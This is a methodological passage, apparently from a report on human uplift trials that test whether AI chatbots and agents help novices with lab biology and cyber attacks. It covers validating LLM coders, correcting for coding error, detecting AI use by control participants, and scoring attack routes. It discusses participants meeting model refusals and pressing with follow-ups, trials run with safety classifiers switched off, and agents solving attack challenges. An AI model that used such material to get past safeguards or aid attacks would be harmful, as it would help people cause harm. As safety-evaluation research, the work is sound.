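Coders' standards can also drift during a long project. To catch this, a team can slip copies of already adjudicated records into the work at the beginning, middle and end, and check whether the labels change. The recoding in Tang and colleagues' hacking competition study was such a check. Each batch should contain records from both arms, because if coders finish the whole AI arm before starting on the controls, any drift will look like an effect of AI.

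The team should report agreement for each code in each arm. An average kappa of 0.80 across nine codes could mean eight codes at 0.85 and one at 0.40, and the weak one may be the code for shortcuts. Pooling the arms can hide a similar weakness. Coders may agree well about the AI arm, where participants typed their intentions into a chat, and poorly about controls, who left only a list of web pages.

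### Language models as coders

A language model can label every record in a trial for much less money than human coders, and it does not get tired. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models are good enough for some labelling tasks and poor at others, and that researchers cannot tell which without testing.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a formal test of whether a model can replace a human coder. It needs at least three human coders and 50 to 100 examples. The researcher removes one human at a time and checks whether the model or that human agrees better with the remaining coders. The model gets a small allowance in this comparison because it is cheaper. It passes if it beats at least half of the humans after a correction for multiple tests. On nine of the ten datasets Calderon and colleagues tried, at least one of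 six models passed with at least one type of prompt.

A newer version of the test produced less encouraging results. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drew three human labels for each item, replaced one with the model's label, and compared Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, a model passes if it adds no more than 10% to the disagreement, with an allowance for sampling error. For example, if humans have an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha can fall to 0.56 with the model included.

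The team ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 35%. Choosing the best prompt for each pairing raised this to 47%, though that figure is somewhat inflated because the prompts were chosen after seeing the results. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. High agreement between humans does not guarantee that a model will do well. On a dataset about loneliness, humans had an alpha of 0.90, but no model passed, and adding the best one under the standard prompt reduced alpha to 0.61.

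Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for the test, but yes-or-no labels need more. A rare code would need more still, because 100 ordinary episodes might include only five shortcuts. They also advise against using the test when the humans' alpha is below 0.2, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In their simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. This type of test can't detect errors that the model and the humans share.

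Passing such a test does not guarantee that a study's conclusions will be correct, either. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to redo 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models for about half. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion did not correlate with how well human coders agreed, and prompt wording explained less than 1% of its variation.

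The 31% needs careful interpretation because Baumann and colleagues treated an effect as real if it was statistically significant with human labels, so a shift in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.06 would count as an error. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the significance threshold, where small changes in the labels can change whether a result is significant. Many uplift trials have results close to the threshold, so these errors are still a concern for them. Newer models may do better than the ones tested in 2025, though the uneven results of Omar and colleagues suggest that the problem remains.

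The same study found that a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect by selecting among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. A team should therefore register the model, its exact version, the prompt and the settings before coding starts. It should also save the model's output, since the company may withdraw that version before anyone can repeat the work.

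For a trial with 150 participants, it is sensible to have a model label common behaviours and search for possible cases of rare ones. Humans then read every case the model flags and a random sample of the rest. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels alone often protected better against false positives than a much larger set of model labels. The error rate was about 10% with human labels alone, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. However, using human labels alone was more likely to miss real effects, which is the more serious error when testing whether a model is dangerous.

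### Correcting for coding errors

If a team knows how often its coder makes mistakes, it can correct the totals without correcting each label. To do this, it needs the coder's sensitivity, which is the share of real cases that the coder marks, and specificity, which is the share of other episodes that the coder leaves unmarked. The team estimates both by comparing the coder's labels with adjudicated human labels on a subset of records called the calibration sample.

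The observed rate combines correctly marked cases with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model marks possible shortcuts in 12% of the AI arm's episodes and 8% of the control arm's, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in both. Corrected for these errors, the rate is (0.12 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 8.2%, in the AI arm and (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85, or 3.5%, in the control arm. The correction raises the ratio between the arms from 1.5 to 2.3.

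The correction is this large because most episodes contain no shortcut. A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore adds nearly five percentage points to each arm's rate, which brings the ratio between the arms closer to one. With these error rates, the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below one in three.

The corrected rates are also less certain than they look. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the interval around a corrected rate that includes uncertainty about the coder's error rates. With 1,000 independent episodes in each arm and a calibration sample of 100 real shortcuts and 100 ordinary episodes, the simple version of the formula gives an interval of about 3% to 13% for the 8.2% rate and zero to about 9% for the 3.5% rate. The ratio of 2.3 between the two rates is therefore very uncertain.

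Roughly four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from the imprecise estimate of specificity. Checking 1,000 ordinary episodes instead of 100 would narrow the AI arm's interval to between about 5% and 11%. The false-alarm rate can be estimated only from ordinary episodes, so a team that has enriched its sample with rare cases can still have too few ordinary ones. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to work out how to divide the human labelling between rare and ordinary episodes.

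An enriched sample does not in itself bias the correction. In simulations in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the average bias stayed below 0.007 when the share of positive cases differed between the calibration sample and the main data. According to the same paper, the estimate becomes unstable as sensitivity and specificity fall, because the correction then involves dividing by a small number, which magnifies every error.

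Correcting a rate for coder error fails completely if the coder is poor enough. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that looked for defects in the conversations of automated transaction agents and detected only about a fifth of the types of defect. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate was zero or below, because no formula can recover cases from a count of zero. The paper also cautions against combining a sensitivity measured for types of defect with a rate measured for turns of conversation. Researchers running an uplift trial would make the same mistake if they measured sensitivity per session and applied it to a rate per message.

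*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides a good model for the calculation. A classifier estimated how often pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. In the calibration set, it had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The team obtained intervals by resampling whole papers 10,000 times and redrawing the sensitivity and specificity each time. An uplift trial could use the same method, resampling participants instead of papers. The team acknowledges that the correction for classifier error assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs, the assumption most likely to fail in a trial with two arms.

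### When errors differ between the arms

The AI arm's records contain more text, more technical language and more confident claims than the controls' records, so a coder may make different mistakes in each arm. In the next table, the observed rates stay at 12% and 8%, sensitivity stays at 0.90 in both arms, and only specificity changes.

| Specificity, AI arm | Specificity, control arm | Corrected rate, AI arm | Corrected rate, control arm | Ratio |
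|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 8.2% | 3.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.91 | 0.95 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.3% | 3.5% | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 8.2% | 1.2% | 6.8 |

If the specificity in the AI arm is 0.91, the difference between the arms disappears. A team that assumed 0.95 for both arms would then wrongly report that shortcuts were more than twice as common with AI, even if it applied the formula correctly.

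Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of this failure when comparing the accuracy of two AI models, which correspond to the trial arms. The diagnostic is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one AI judge scored 0.38 on answers from the first model and 0.09 on answers from the second. Applying a shared correction to both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction could be worse than no correction.

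A coder with higher overall accuracy can still give a worse estimate of the treatment effect if errors are more common in one trial group. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug trial with 10,000 patients and a true effect of 1.0 on the scale of their statistical model. A coder with 85% accuracy and random errors gave an estimate of 0.62. A coder with 93.6% accuracy who missed more cases in the treatment group gave 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy who missed more in the control group gave 1.43.

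Yang and Wang also used eight language models to rescore pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. Human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. The models, using the same rubric, gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, so the choice of model changed the size of the effect but not its direction. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones did not come closest to the human estimate. The human scores may also contain errors, but a reader who saw only one model's result could not tell how much the estimate depended on the choice of model.

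The team can address this by using a separate calibration sample for each arm, but this can require a lot of checking. With 100 ordinary episodes per arm, the confidence interval for the difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.91 extends about seven percentage points either side, so the team could easily miss the gap that erased the effect in the table. With 500 per arm, it still extends about three points. If the team can't check that many episodes, it should report a range of results under different error rates, as in the table, instead of one corrected ratio.

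### The refusal code in the Scale and SecureBio study

In the Scale and SecureBio study, Zhang and colleagues used language models to code participants' writing. They report no comparison with human labels and no agreement statistic. They cite an earlier study that found this kind of AI-assisted analysis sound, but Omar and colleagues' results show how much a model's performance depends on the task. Without validation, nobody can calculate the sensitivity or specificity of any code in the study.

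One result suggests a problem with at least one code. The undefined "LLM refusal" code applies to 22.1% of the control arm and 24.7% of the AI arm. The closest definition in the codebook is for "jailbreak difficulty", which covers struggles with safety filters and refusal messages, but the paper reports that code only for the AI arm.

Contamination is the most worrying explanation. Zhang and colleagues tracked model use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. For contamination to explain the 22.1%, controls would have had to use a chatbot, meet a refusal and mention it in a report to the researchers. If rule-breakers met and mentioned refusals as often as people in the AI arm did, about 89% of the control arm must have broken the rules (22.1 ÷ 24.7). That much cheating is hard to reconcile with the large gap in accuracy between the arms. A few controls may have cheated,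 but probably not enough to account for most of the 22.1%.

Miscoding is more plausible. After each task, controls answered a question about which obstacles a language model might have helped them overcome. Their answers would naturally mention language models while describing being stuck, which a careless coder could mistake for a refusal. The table counts anyone who received the code at least once, so even a small error rate per response could inflate the total. If each unit in the table covered ten responses, a false-alarm rate of 2.5% per response would be enough to mark 22% of the units. Some of the paper's analysis also used automatic text patterns, and a pattern matching phrases such as "could not" would often mistake being stuck for a refusal. The paper does not specify which method produced the refusal code.

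The code may also have covered more than its name suggests, such as any remark about a model being unavailable or unhelpful. The coder could then have correctly applied it to controls. Or it may have recorded cases in which the model doing the coding refused to process a passage about dangerous biology, which would explain why the code was missing from the codebook and similarly common in both arms. In the analysis of individual responses, the estimated difference between the arms was −1.9 percentage points, with an interval from −13.7 to 8.3. This second explanation is speculative, but a code for refusals that participants met should have been more common among people with access to the models.

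If miscoding is the explanation, the rate in the control arm is a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The corrected rate for the AI arm is then (0.247 − 0.221) ÷ (0.90 − 0.221), or about 4%, assuming that no control participant really met a refusal, that the code has a sensitivity of 0.90 and that false alarms are equally common in both arms. With so few participants, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to more than 20%. The refusal code is therefore almost useless for measuring how often the models' safeguards intervened. Someone with access to the data could probably find out in an afternoon which explanation is right by reading the control-arm passages labelled as refusals.

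## Checking who used AI, in both arms

Control participants in the Scale and SecureBio study wrote about refusals, but their comments cannot settle whether they used a chatbot. Records of what they did would be better evidence, but researchers first have to decide what counts as using AI. One person may have opened the chat once, while another may have built a whole answer from the chatbot's advice. A trial that puts both in a single "used AI" category can't show how much help its participants received.

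### Five levels of use

"Used AI" can mean at least five things, and each needs a different record.

| Level | Record that shows it | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Had access | Assignment list, login records | An account may exist but not work, or may lack the newest model |
| Sent a prompt | Chat log | Greetings, tests and unrelated questions also count as prompts |
| Received a usable answer | Chat log, read by someone who knows the task | A confident wrong answer looks usable to a coder without expertise |
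| Acted on the answer | Drafts, pastes, commands, requests for materials, video | The participant may have had the same idea from another source |
| Depended on it for success | No single record | Acting on advice does not prove that the person needed it |

Each level normally requires the one before it. The main exception is the AI-written summary that some search engines place above their results. It gives people an answer without a prompt, so a control participant can receive one by accident.

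Even access to a model can vary within an arm. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection for the Scale and SecureBio study, and Zhang and colleagues report that only 11% of participants used it. Although Opus 4 was among the models provided, the study is therefore weak evidence about what that model adds.

Dependence is the hardest level to establish, because it is a claim about what would have happened without AI. In the invented trial from earlier, 30 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 without it. If AI never caused anyone to fail, about 20 of the 30 successes depended on it, but nobody can tell which 20. Process evidence can rule out some people, such as a participant who never opened the chat. It can also weaken the case that others depended on AI. The participant in the sourdough example took a 12-hour rising time from the AI and then found the same figure in a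 baker's chart, so they might well have found it without AI.

A person can also depend on advice from much earlier in the task. In the RAND cyber trial, uplift for novices was strongest on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. If so, a novice could finish the later steps without prompting the chatbot and still owe their success to it. Researchers who looked for AI output only in the final step would miss this earlier help.

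### Tracing an answer into the work

Researchers can find copied text by comparing each submission with the AI replies that came before it. They first remove the wording of the task and anything the participant typed in a prompt, because chatbots often repeat both. They then search for shared sequences of, for example, eight or more words.

Some matches between submissions and chatbot replies will be coincidences, since two people who explain the same procedure will share some phrases. Researchers can use the control arm to estimate how many. Suppose they compare both arms' submissions with the same set of chatbot replies and find matches in 60% of the AI arm's submissions and 15% of the controls'. If the controls followed the rules, roughly 15 of the 60 percentage points are coincidence or come from web pages that both the chatbot and the participants used. The comparison can also expose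 rule-breaking, because a control whose submission shares a 40-word passage with a chatbot reply needs an explanation.

Word matching misses paraphrased text, so researchers can also look for distinctive details, such as an unusual number or an odd order of steps. Mistakes are especially useful because people working independently seldom make the same strange error. The dated request forms in the Active Site trial could provide such evidence. If someone requested a wrong item ten minutes after a chatbot recommended it, and controls rarely requested that item, the chatbot's advice probably prompted the request.

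A paste that is exactly as long as a passage in a recent AI reply can show that the participant used the reply, even when the logger saves no text. For physical or command-line work, a rater can list the specific instructions in each reply and check whether the participant carried them out within a set time. The team should register this time limit in advance, because if it is long enough, almost any action will come after some piece of advice.

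None of these methods is good at detecting advice to stop. A chatbot that persuades someone to abandon a hopeless approach may save them a week, but the only sign of this in the records is the absence of the work they would have done.

### Usage in the Active Site trial

The Active Site logs provide good data on the first two levels. All 77 people in the AI arm had access, and 75 used the chatbots. The other two withdrew within 48 hours without opening them. The average of 23 prompts a day is about one every ten minutes of a session. Total use per person ranged from near zero to 1.4 million tokens, or about 38,000 tokens a session for someone who attended 37 sessions. People at the lower end worked under nearly the same conditions as the controls.

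Participants in the AI arm ran fewer web searches, which supports the chat logs because it suggests that they were replacing searches with prompts. The drop may overstate how much prompts replaced web searching, since searches run by the chatbot don't appear in the participant's own search history.

The 40% of AI-arm participants with no recorded image uploads may have missed useful help, because novices may struggle to describe unhealthy cells in words.

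Hong and colleagues reasonably suggest that both arms rated YouTube most helpful because video teaches physical technique better than text does. But their comparison slightly disadvantages AI, because they compared YouTube with each chatbot separately and participants divided their use among three companies' products. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Gemini for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. Chatbots as a group might have ranked higher.

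The transcripts suggest that the third level varied by task. Participants got step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and materials. The arms also differed most on growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3% of controls. This fits the idea that AI helped where its answers were usable, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

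Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the AI arm also became less confident that the chatbots had helped them. If their use of the chatbots fell over the weeks, a total for the whole trial would not show it, so teams running long trials should report usage week by week.

The trial's engagement rule required only one documented interaction in eight weeks, so it used almost none of this information. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the team assigned them to an arm. If that course counted as an interaction, every participant had satisfied the rule before learning whether they would have AI. Even if the course didn't count, a single web search was enough, and hardly anyone could work in the laboratory for eight weeks without doing one.

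The committee that decided whom to include in the per-protocol analysis used attendance logs and task completion times. It did not know which arm each participant was in, which protected its decisions from bias but also prevented it from considering chat use. The analysis could therefore include a control participant who secretly used a chatbot every evening.

A stricter rule, such as requiring prompts in at least half of all sessions, would describe adherence much better. But it would be a poor way to choose whom to analyse, because heavier users are not comparable with a randomly assigned control arm. This also makes it difficult to judge whether heavier users did better.

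### Refusals as help not received

When the model refuses a request, the participant has sent a prompt but has not received a usable answer. In the RAND cyber trial, half of the AI arm, or about 39 people, met refusals. About 16 of them, or one in five of the whole arm, needed three or more follow-ups.

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that refusals made participants less efficient. To see how much help participants lost to refusals, a coder needs to record whether the model later answered each refused request, because that shows whether the help was delayed or never received. The model may also reply politely but leave out the part that mattered, which only a coder who knows the subject will notice.

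The share of prompts refused is a misleading measure of lost help. Someone who asks for the same thing four times and gets it on the fourth attempt has a refusal rate of 75% but has lost no help, while someone who gives up after one refusal has lost all of it. It is better to group prompts by the information sought and report in how many groups the chatbot eventually provided it.

Comparing participants who met refusals with those who did not can also mislead. Requests are likely to become more sensitive as an attack progresses, so the participants who get furthest may meet the most refusals. They could then complete the task more often even if every refusal held them back. Comparing participants at the same step of the task avoids some of this problem.

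How to interpret refusals depends on the trial's purpose. If a government wants to know the effect of a chatbot as the company sells it, refusals are part of the product, and the intention-to-treat estimate correctly includes their effect. If it wants to know what would happen if the safeguards failed, the same estimate is probably too low. The Active Site trial comes closer to answering the second question because the models' safety classifiers were switched off. Models can still decline requests because of their training, though, so there may have been refusals in that trial too.

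### Looking for AI use among controls

Besides contamination, Paskov and colleagues warn of spillover, in which the effects of AI reach controls through other people. A control who copies a technique from a friend in the AI arm benefits from a chatbot without breaking any rule against using one. Controls can also open a chatbot on their phones, and one of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a bigger problem than in drug trials, where people who don't receive the drug probably can't get it.

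Researchers have four main ways to deal with contamination, and each leaves a different gap.

| Method | What it can do | What it misses | What it can mistake for AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Prevent AI use on study devices and networks | Personal phones, use at home, tools missing from the block list | Attempts to open a blocked page by accident |
| Platform log | Show whether a control used the study's own AI tools | Every other chatbot | Someone else's use of a control's account |
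| Self-report | Reveal use anywhere, including at home | Use that people hide, forget or do not recognise as AI | Use unrelated to the task |
| Keystroke check | Show text that the participant did not type | Retyped answers, borrowed ideas, advice on physical work | Dictation, or pasting from one's own notes |

Active Site relied mainly on device and network firewalls, which blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Controls could read discussion forums but not post on them. The two arms worked in separate rooms, which would have limited spillover during sessions. The rules also banned studying for the tasks outside study hours, but the firewalls could not enforce this at home. Controls may also have become more tempted to use AI, since they had all taken the course on using it and their belief that it would have helped them grew between the second and eighth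 weeks.

The Scale and SecureBio study relied more on trust. Zhang and colleagues told controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. The platform's log would have shown if a control used the study's own models. But most controls who deliberately broke the rules would probably have used a chatbot the researchers weren't monitoring, so a clean log is mainly evidence against accidental use.

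Active Site had to rely on self-reports to measure AI use outside the laboratory. In a survey at the end of the study or on withdrawal, 65 of the 76 controls said they had never used an AI tool during the study, two said they had used one once, and two said they had used one occasionally. The other seven did not answer. The four who reported using AI were about 6% of the 69 who answered. If all seven of the others had also used AI, the figure would be 11 of 76, or 14%.

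The survey question was imprecise. "Occasionally" covered up to a quarter of sessions, which could mean nine of the 39. The question also asked whether people had ever used an AI tool during the study, without mentioning the laboratory tasks, so a control who had asked ChatGPT for a recipe should strictly have answered yes. Hong and colleagues treat the four as having used AI for help with the study, and report that excluding them changed no conclusions. That result is more informative than the number of users, because only five controls completed the core tasks, and if even one of them had relied on a chatbot, it would have mattered more than several controls using one and failing.

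Comparing the results of two imperfect methods can give a rough estimate of how many AI users both missed. Suppose four controls admit in a survey that they used AI, and browser records show that six did, with two people in both groups. The records therefore cover half of those who admitted it. If they also cover half of the other controls who used AI, about 12 controls used it in total. This is probably an underestimate, because people careful enough to leave no record are also less likely to admit using AI.

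An article from Stanford Graduate School of Business on AI use in online surveys reports that directly asking participants not to use AI can reduce AI use, and mentions code that blocks copying and pasting. But blocking pasting removes the clearest trace of AI use, and a participant determined to cheat can retype the answer. In an uplift trial, it may be wiser to allow pasting and log it.

### Keystroke checks and the Prolific study

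The best example of a keystroke check comes from online surveys. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed typing data collected between May and July 2025 from 928 people in three studies on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in research. A program embedded in the survey flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers compared each flagged person's keystrokes with their final answer by hand, to judge whether the person could have typed it.

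About 9% of participants, or roughly 84 people, were confirmed to have cheated despite measures to deter it. They outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations and were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, which may mean that some were using proxies. Their questionnaire answers were also less consistent.

The paper describes the 9% only as "consistent with AI assistance or other forms of outsourced responding". The manual check can show that someone did not type an answer, but not where the answer came from. A person who dictates, or who drafts in a word processor to avoid losing work, could fail the check despite having written the answer themselves. The large gap in performance makes it unlikely that most of the 84 were such cases.

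The check also misses people who read a chatbot's answer on their phone and type it into the survey, because they press about as many keys as an honest participant. The team examined only flagged participants by hand, so it could not estimate how many people it missed this way. The 9% figure is more likely to be too low than too high as a measure of AI use, though errors in both directions make it uncertain.

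Estimates from other surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a human, but 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth company. Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute found nearly half of respondents copying and pasting answers. These studies looked at different people and counted different things, so an uplift trial can't borrow a contamination rate from them and has to measure its own.

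Contamination at the Prolific rate would moderately reduce the measured effect of AI. In the invented trial where AI raises success from 10% to 30%, if 9% of the control arm used AI, that arm's success rate would be 11.8%. The difference between the arms would fall from 20 percentage points to 18.2, and the ratio from 3.0 to 2.5.

More detailed typing data may help identify answers retyped from an AI. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, recorded 69 people to compare their typing when they wrote unaided, paraphrased ChatGPT's answers and retyped them. Niu (2025), in *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, describes a similar approach already used for the Duolingo English Test, in which a system looks for copy-typing in keystroke and mouse data and flags suspected cases for human proctors.

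Bucknell University reports that a later study from the same research group added 90 participants, some of whom tried to disguise AI-assisted writing. Models trained on typing patterns performed well under controlled conditions, though some of the models at first failed to detect forged patterns. In several tests, human reviewers and other methods that relied only on the finished text did little better than guessing. Researchers running an uplift trial could use such a model to choose which controls' records to read closely, but they should be reluctant to exclude anyone based on its output alone. Participants under time pressure on a technical task may type quite differently from volunteers writing short essays.

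### When an agent does the work

All these methods assume that a person acts on the AI's answer. An AI agent can run commands, edit files and read the results itself, so "Acted on the answer" is no longer a useful level. The participant's keystroke log may contain one sentence followed by an hour without typing. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) makes a similar distinction for online studies, between people who use AI for part of a task and people who hand over the whole study to an agent.

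With an agent, the main evidence is its action record (a time-stamped list of every command, file change and result), along with the person's messages and approvals. Coders have to label the person's share separately. In the invented example below, someone asks an agent to repair a program that converts recipes from cups to grams.

| Event | Who decided | Who carried it out | Type of human contribution |
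|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the program to be repaired | Person | Person | Goal |
| Searches the code and changes two lines | Agent | Agent | None |
| Approves the change without opening it | Agent | Person | Routine |
| Restarts the agent after it freezes | Person | Person | Routine |
| Points out that flour and sugar have different densities | Person | Person | Substantive |
| Corrects the calculation and tests it | Agent | Agent | None |

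Counting actions would give the agent nearly all the credit, since searching the code might take 200 commands, even though the program might have stayed wrong without the remark about flour. It would also count the approval as an action by the person, though it contributed only permission. Coding the type of contribution accounts for both cases.

In RAND's comparison of agents with the participants in its cyber trial, the researchers running the agents contributed almost nothing of substance. Sperisen and colleagues wrote simple prompts and otherwise intervened only minimally, to work around processes that had stopped responding, so the agent deserves nearly all the credit for solving the challenges. Somebody still had to install the program and notice when it was stuck, and researchers who already knew the challenges may have found this easier than a novice would.

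This was not a randomised comparison, and both the models and the way of using them had changed since the trial. The results show that an agent can do the work, but not how much a novice helps or hinders it. A trial could measure this by comparing people working with an agent against the same agent running alone from a fixed prompt. If the agent succeeds equally often alone, the participants are contributing little, and the control arm's skill is almost irrelevant to what an attacker could achieve.

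Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Counting both runs as independent successes would overstate what the second model could do alone. Researchers can prevent this by resetting the target before each run, and they should record which model took each step.

Results from teams that combine people and AI are harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a 72-hour security competition in which about 73% of 120 AI-agent teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. People oversaw the agents, and without a record of what those people did, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the agents. The teams also seem to have chosen their own category, so the agent teams may have been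 more skilled to begin with.

A control participant who runs an AI agent on a study computer is easy to detect, because commands appear with hardly any typing. But the participant could instead run the agent at home and bring in only the finished file. Saved drafts are then the best check, because they would show the work arriving complete, without the failed attempts that usually come first.

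## Judging whether participants followed a plausible attack strategy

A participant can use AI heavily and still work in a way that no real attacker would. Whether a strategy is plausible depends on three separate judgements, and a participant can pass one and fail the others. The table illustrates them with the invented trial about baking sourdough in a cold kitchen.

| Judgement | Who can make it | Example of a failure |
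|---|---|---|
| The route could work outside the trial | Someone with practical experience of the task | Plans a two-hour rise at 16°C, which would leave the dough flat |
| A person with the assumed skill and resources might choose it | Someone who studies the people the trial is meant to represent | Plans to buy a bakery's heated cabinet to make one loaf |
| The participant pursued it coherently | A coder with the timeline | Copies one line from each of five recipes that contradict each other |

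Each failure affects the result differently. If a route could not work outside the trial, success by that route is not evidence of real capability. If the route would work but the assumed person would not choose it, the result may still apply to someone richer or better trained. Incoherent work is harder to interpret, because the participant may have been lucky, confused or bored.

A strategy can be plausible without being good. Real novices make mistakes, and a rater who marks participants down for every mistake is measuring skill, which is one of the things AI is supposed to change. For the same reason, researchers should not exclude participants who chose poor routes. If AI helps people avoid hopeless routes, more control participants than AI users will take them, and excluding everyone who did would remove part of the measured effect.

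Research on problem-solving tests offers some guidance on judging coherence. *Mapping Background Variables With Sequential Patterns in Problem-Solving Environments* describes earlier work in which stronger performers recovered from their initial mistakes, while weaker ones hesitated, for example by clicking "cancel" repeatedly. What someone does after a mistake is therefore more informative than the mistake itself. Wide exploration is harder to interpret, because a participant who opens thirty pages in the first hour may be searching aimlessly or sensibly learning an unfamiliar subject. *Investigating Planning and Non-Targeted Exploration in PIAAC 2012*, which uses an international survey of adults' skills, sets out to validate log-based measures of planning and aimless exploration. An uplift trial would need to validate its own measures in a similar way.

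### Building reference paths

To judge participants' routes consistently, a team needs reference paths made by experts. The experts first have to agree on what kind of attacker to assume, because a beginner with a laptop and a free weekend has different options from a funded team with a year.

At least two experts independently write out plausible attack routes before anyone reads the trial's logs. Experts tend to describe what they would do themselves, so it helps to ask one of them for routes a beginner would find, and to add any new routes from the pilot. The team merges the routes into a branching map. For each step, the map should show whether every route needs it, whether it can swap order with another step, and which record would show that someone had done it. It should also mark anything the trial supplies, such as a working laboratory. Finally, someone who did not write the map tries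 to follow it.

In some tasks nobody can define the best route in advance, because the right move depends on what has happened so far. *Advancing Methodology for Social Science Research Using Alternate Reality Games* (2021) suggests using an expert player's recorded moves as the reference, after matching them to the participant's situation. Suitable recordings already exist for cyber trials. SRI, an American research institute, recorded people attacking a practice network at four events between March and May 2025 to study how attackers change strategy when they meet countermeasures. It recorded 11 hours of activity per participant. Recordings like these include the detours and dead ends that experts leave out when they write a route from memory, but the people who attend such events are probably more skilled than the novices in most uplift trials.

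Evaluators can partly choose how many steps to divide an attack into. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute tested AI models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. A longer list gives more information about people who fail, but the steps are rarely equally difficult, so someone who completes 16 of 32 may be nowhere near halfway if the hard ones come last. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on bottlenecks, where a little extra help could lead to many more successful attacks. A team could do this by marking the bottlenecks on the map and reporting results for them separately.

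### Comparing sequences of steps

Once each step is coded as a letter, a computer can compare a participant's sequence with a reference path. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) defines as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other.

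If the reference path is ABCDEF, a participant who takes AGHEF, a valid alternative, has an edit distance of 3, because B is replaced with G, C is replaced with H and D is deleted. A participant who takes AF, a shortcut that works only in the trial, has a distance of 4, because B, C, D and E are deleted. Edit distance barely separates the two routes because it counts changed letters, not what the steps achieve.

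A related measure wrongly ranks the shortcut, AF, as closer to the reference than the valid alternative, AGHEF. *Modified Needleman–Wunsch algorithm for clinical pathway clustering*, a paper on comparing patients' routes through medical care, describes removing the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order and looking at what is left. AGHEF shares A, E and F with the reference, which leaves BCD in the reference and GH in the alternative, or five steps in total. AF shares A and F, which leaves only the four steps BCDE in the reference.

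The next table adds the alternative as a second reference path and includes two more participants. The last column shows the number of steps taken divided by five, the length of the shortest valid route the experts listed.

| Sequence | What the participant did | Distance from ABCDEF | Distance from the nearer reference | Steps ÷ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGHEF | Took the valid alternative | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
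| AF | Took the shortcut | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| ABXCXDXEXF | Completed the first route with four wasted steps | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| AJF | Found a valid route that nobody had foreseen | 4 | 3 | 0.6 |

Adding the second reference path fixes the most obvious problem, since the valid alternative now has a distance of zero. But the person who completed every necessary step and wasted four others still has a larger distance than the one who took the shortcut. Adding more reference paths can't increase anyone's distance from the nearest one, so a long list can also bring shortcuts closer to a valid path. If experts added a three-step route AEF, the shortcut would be only one edit away from it.

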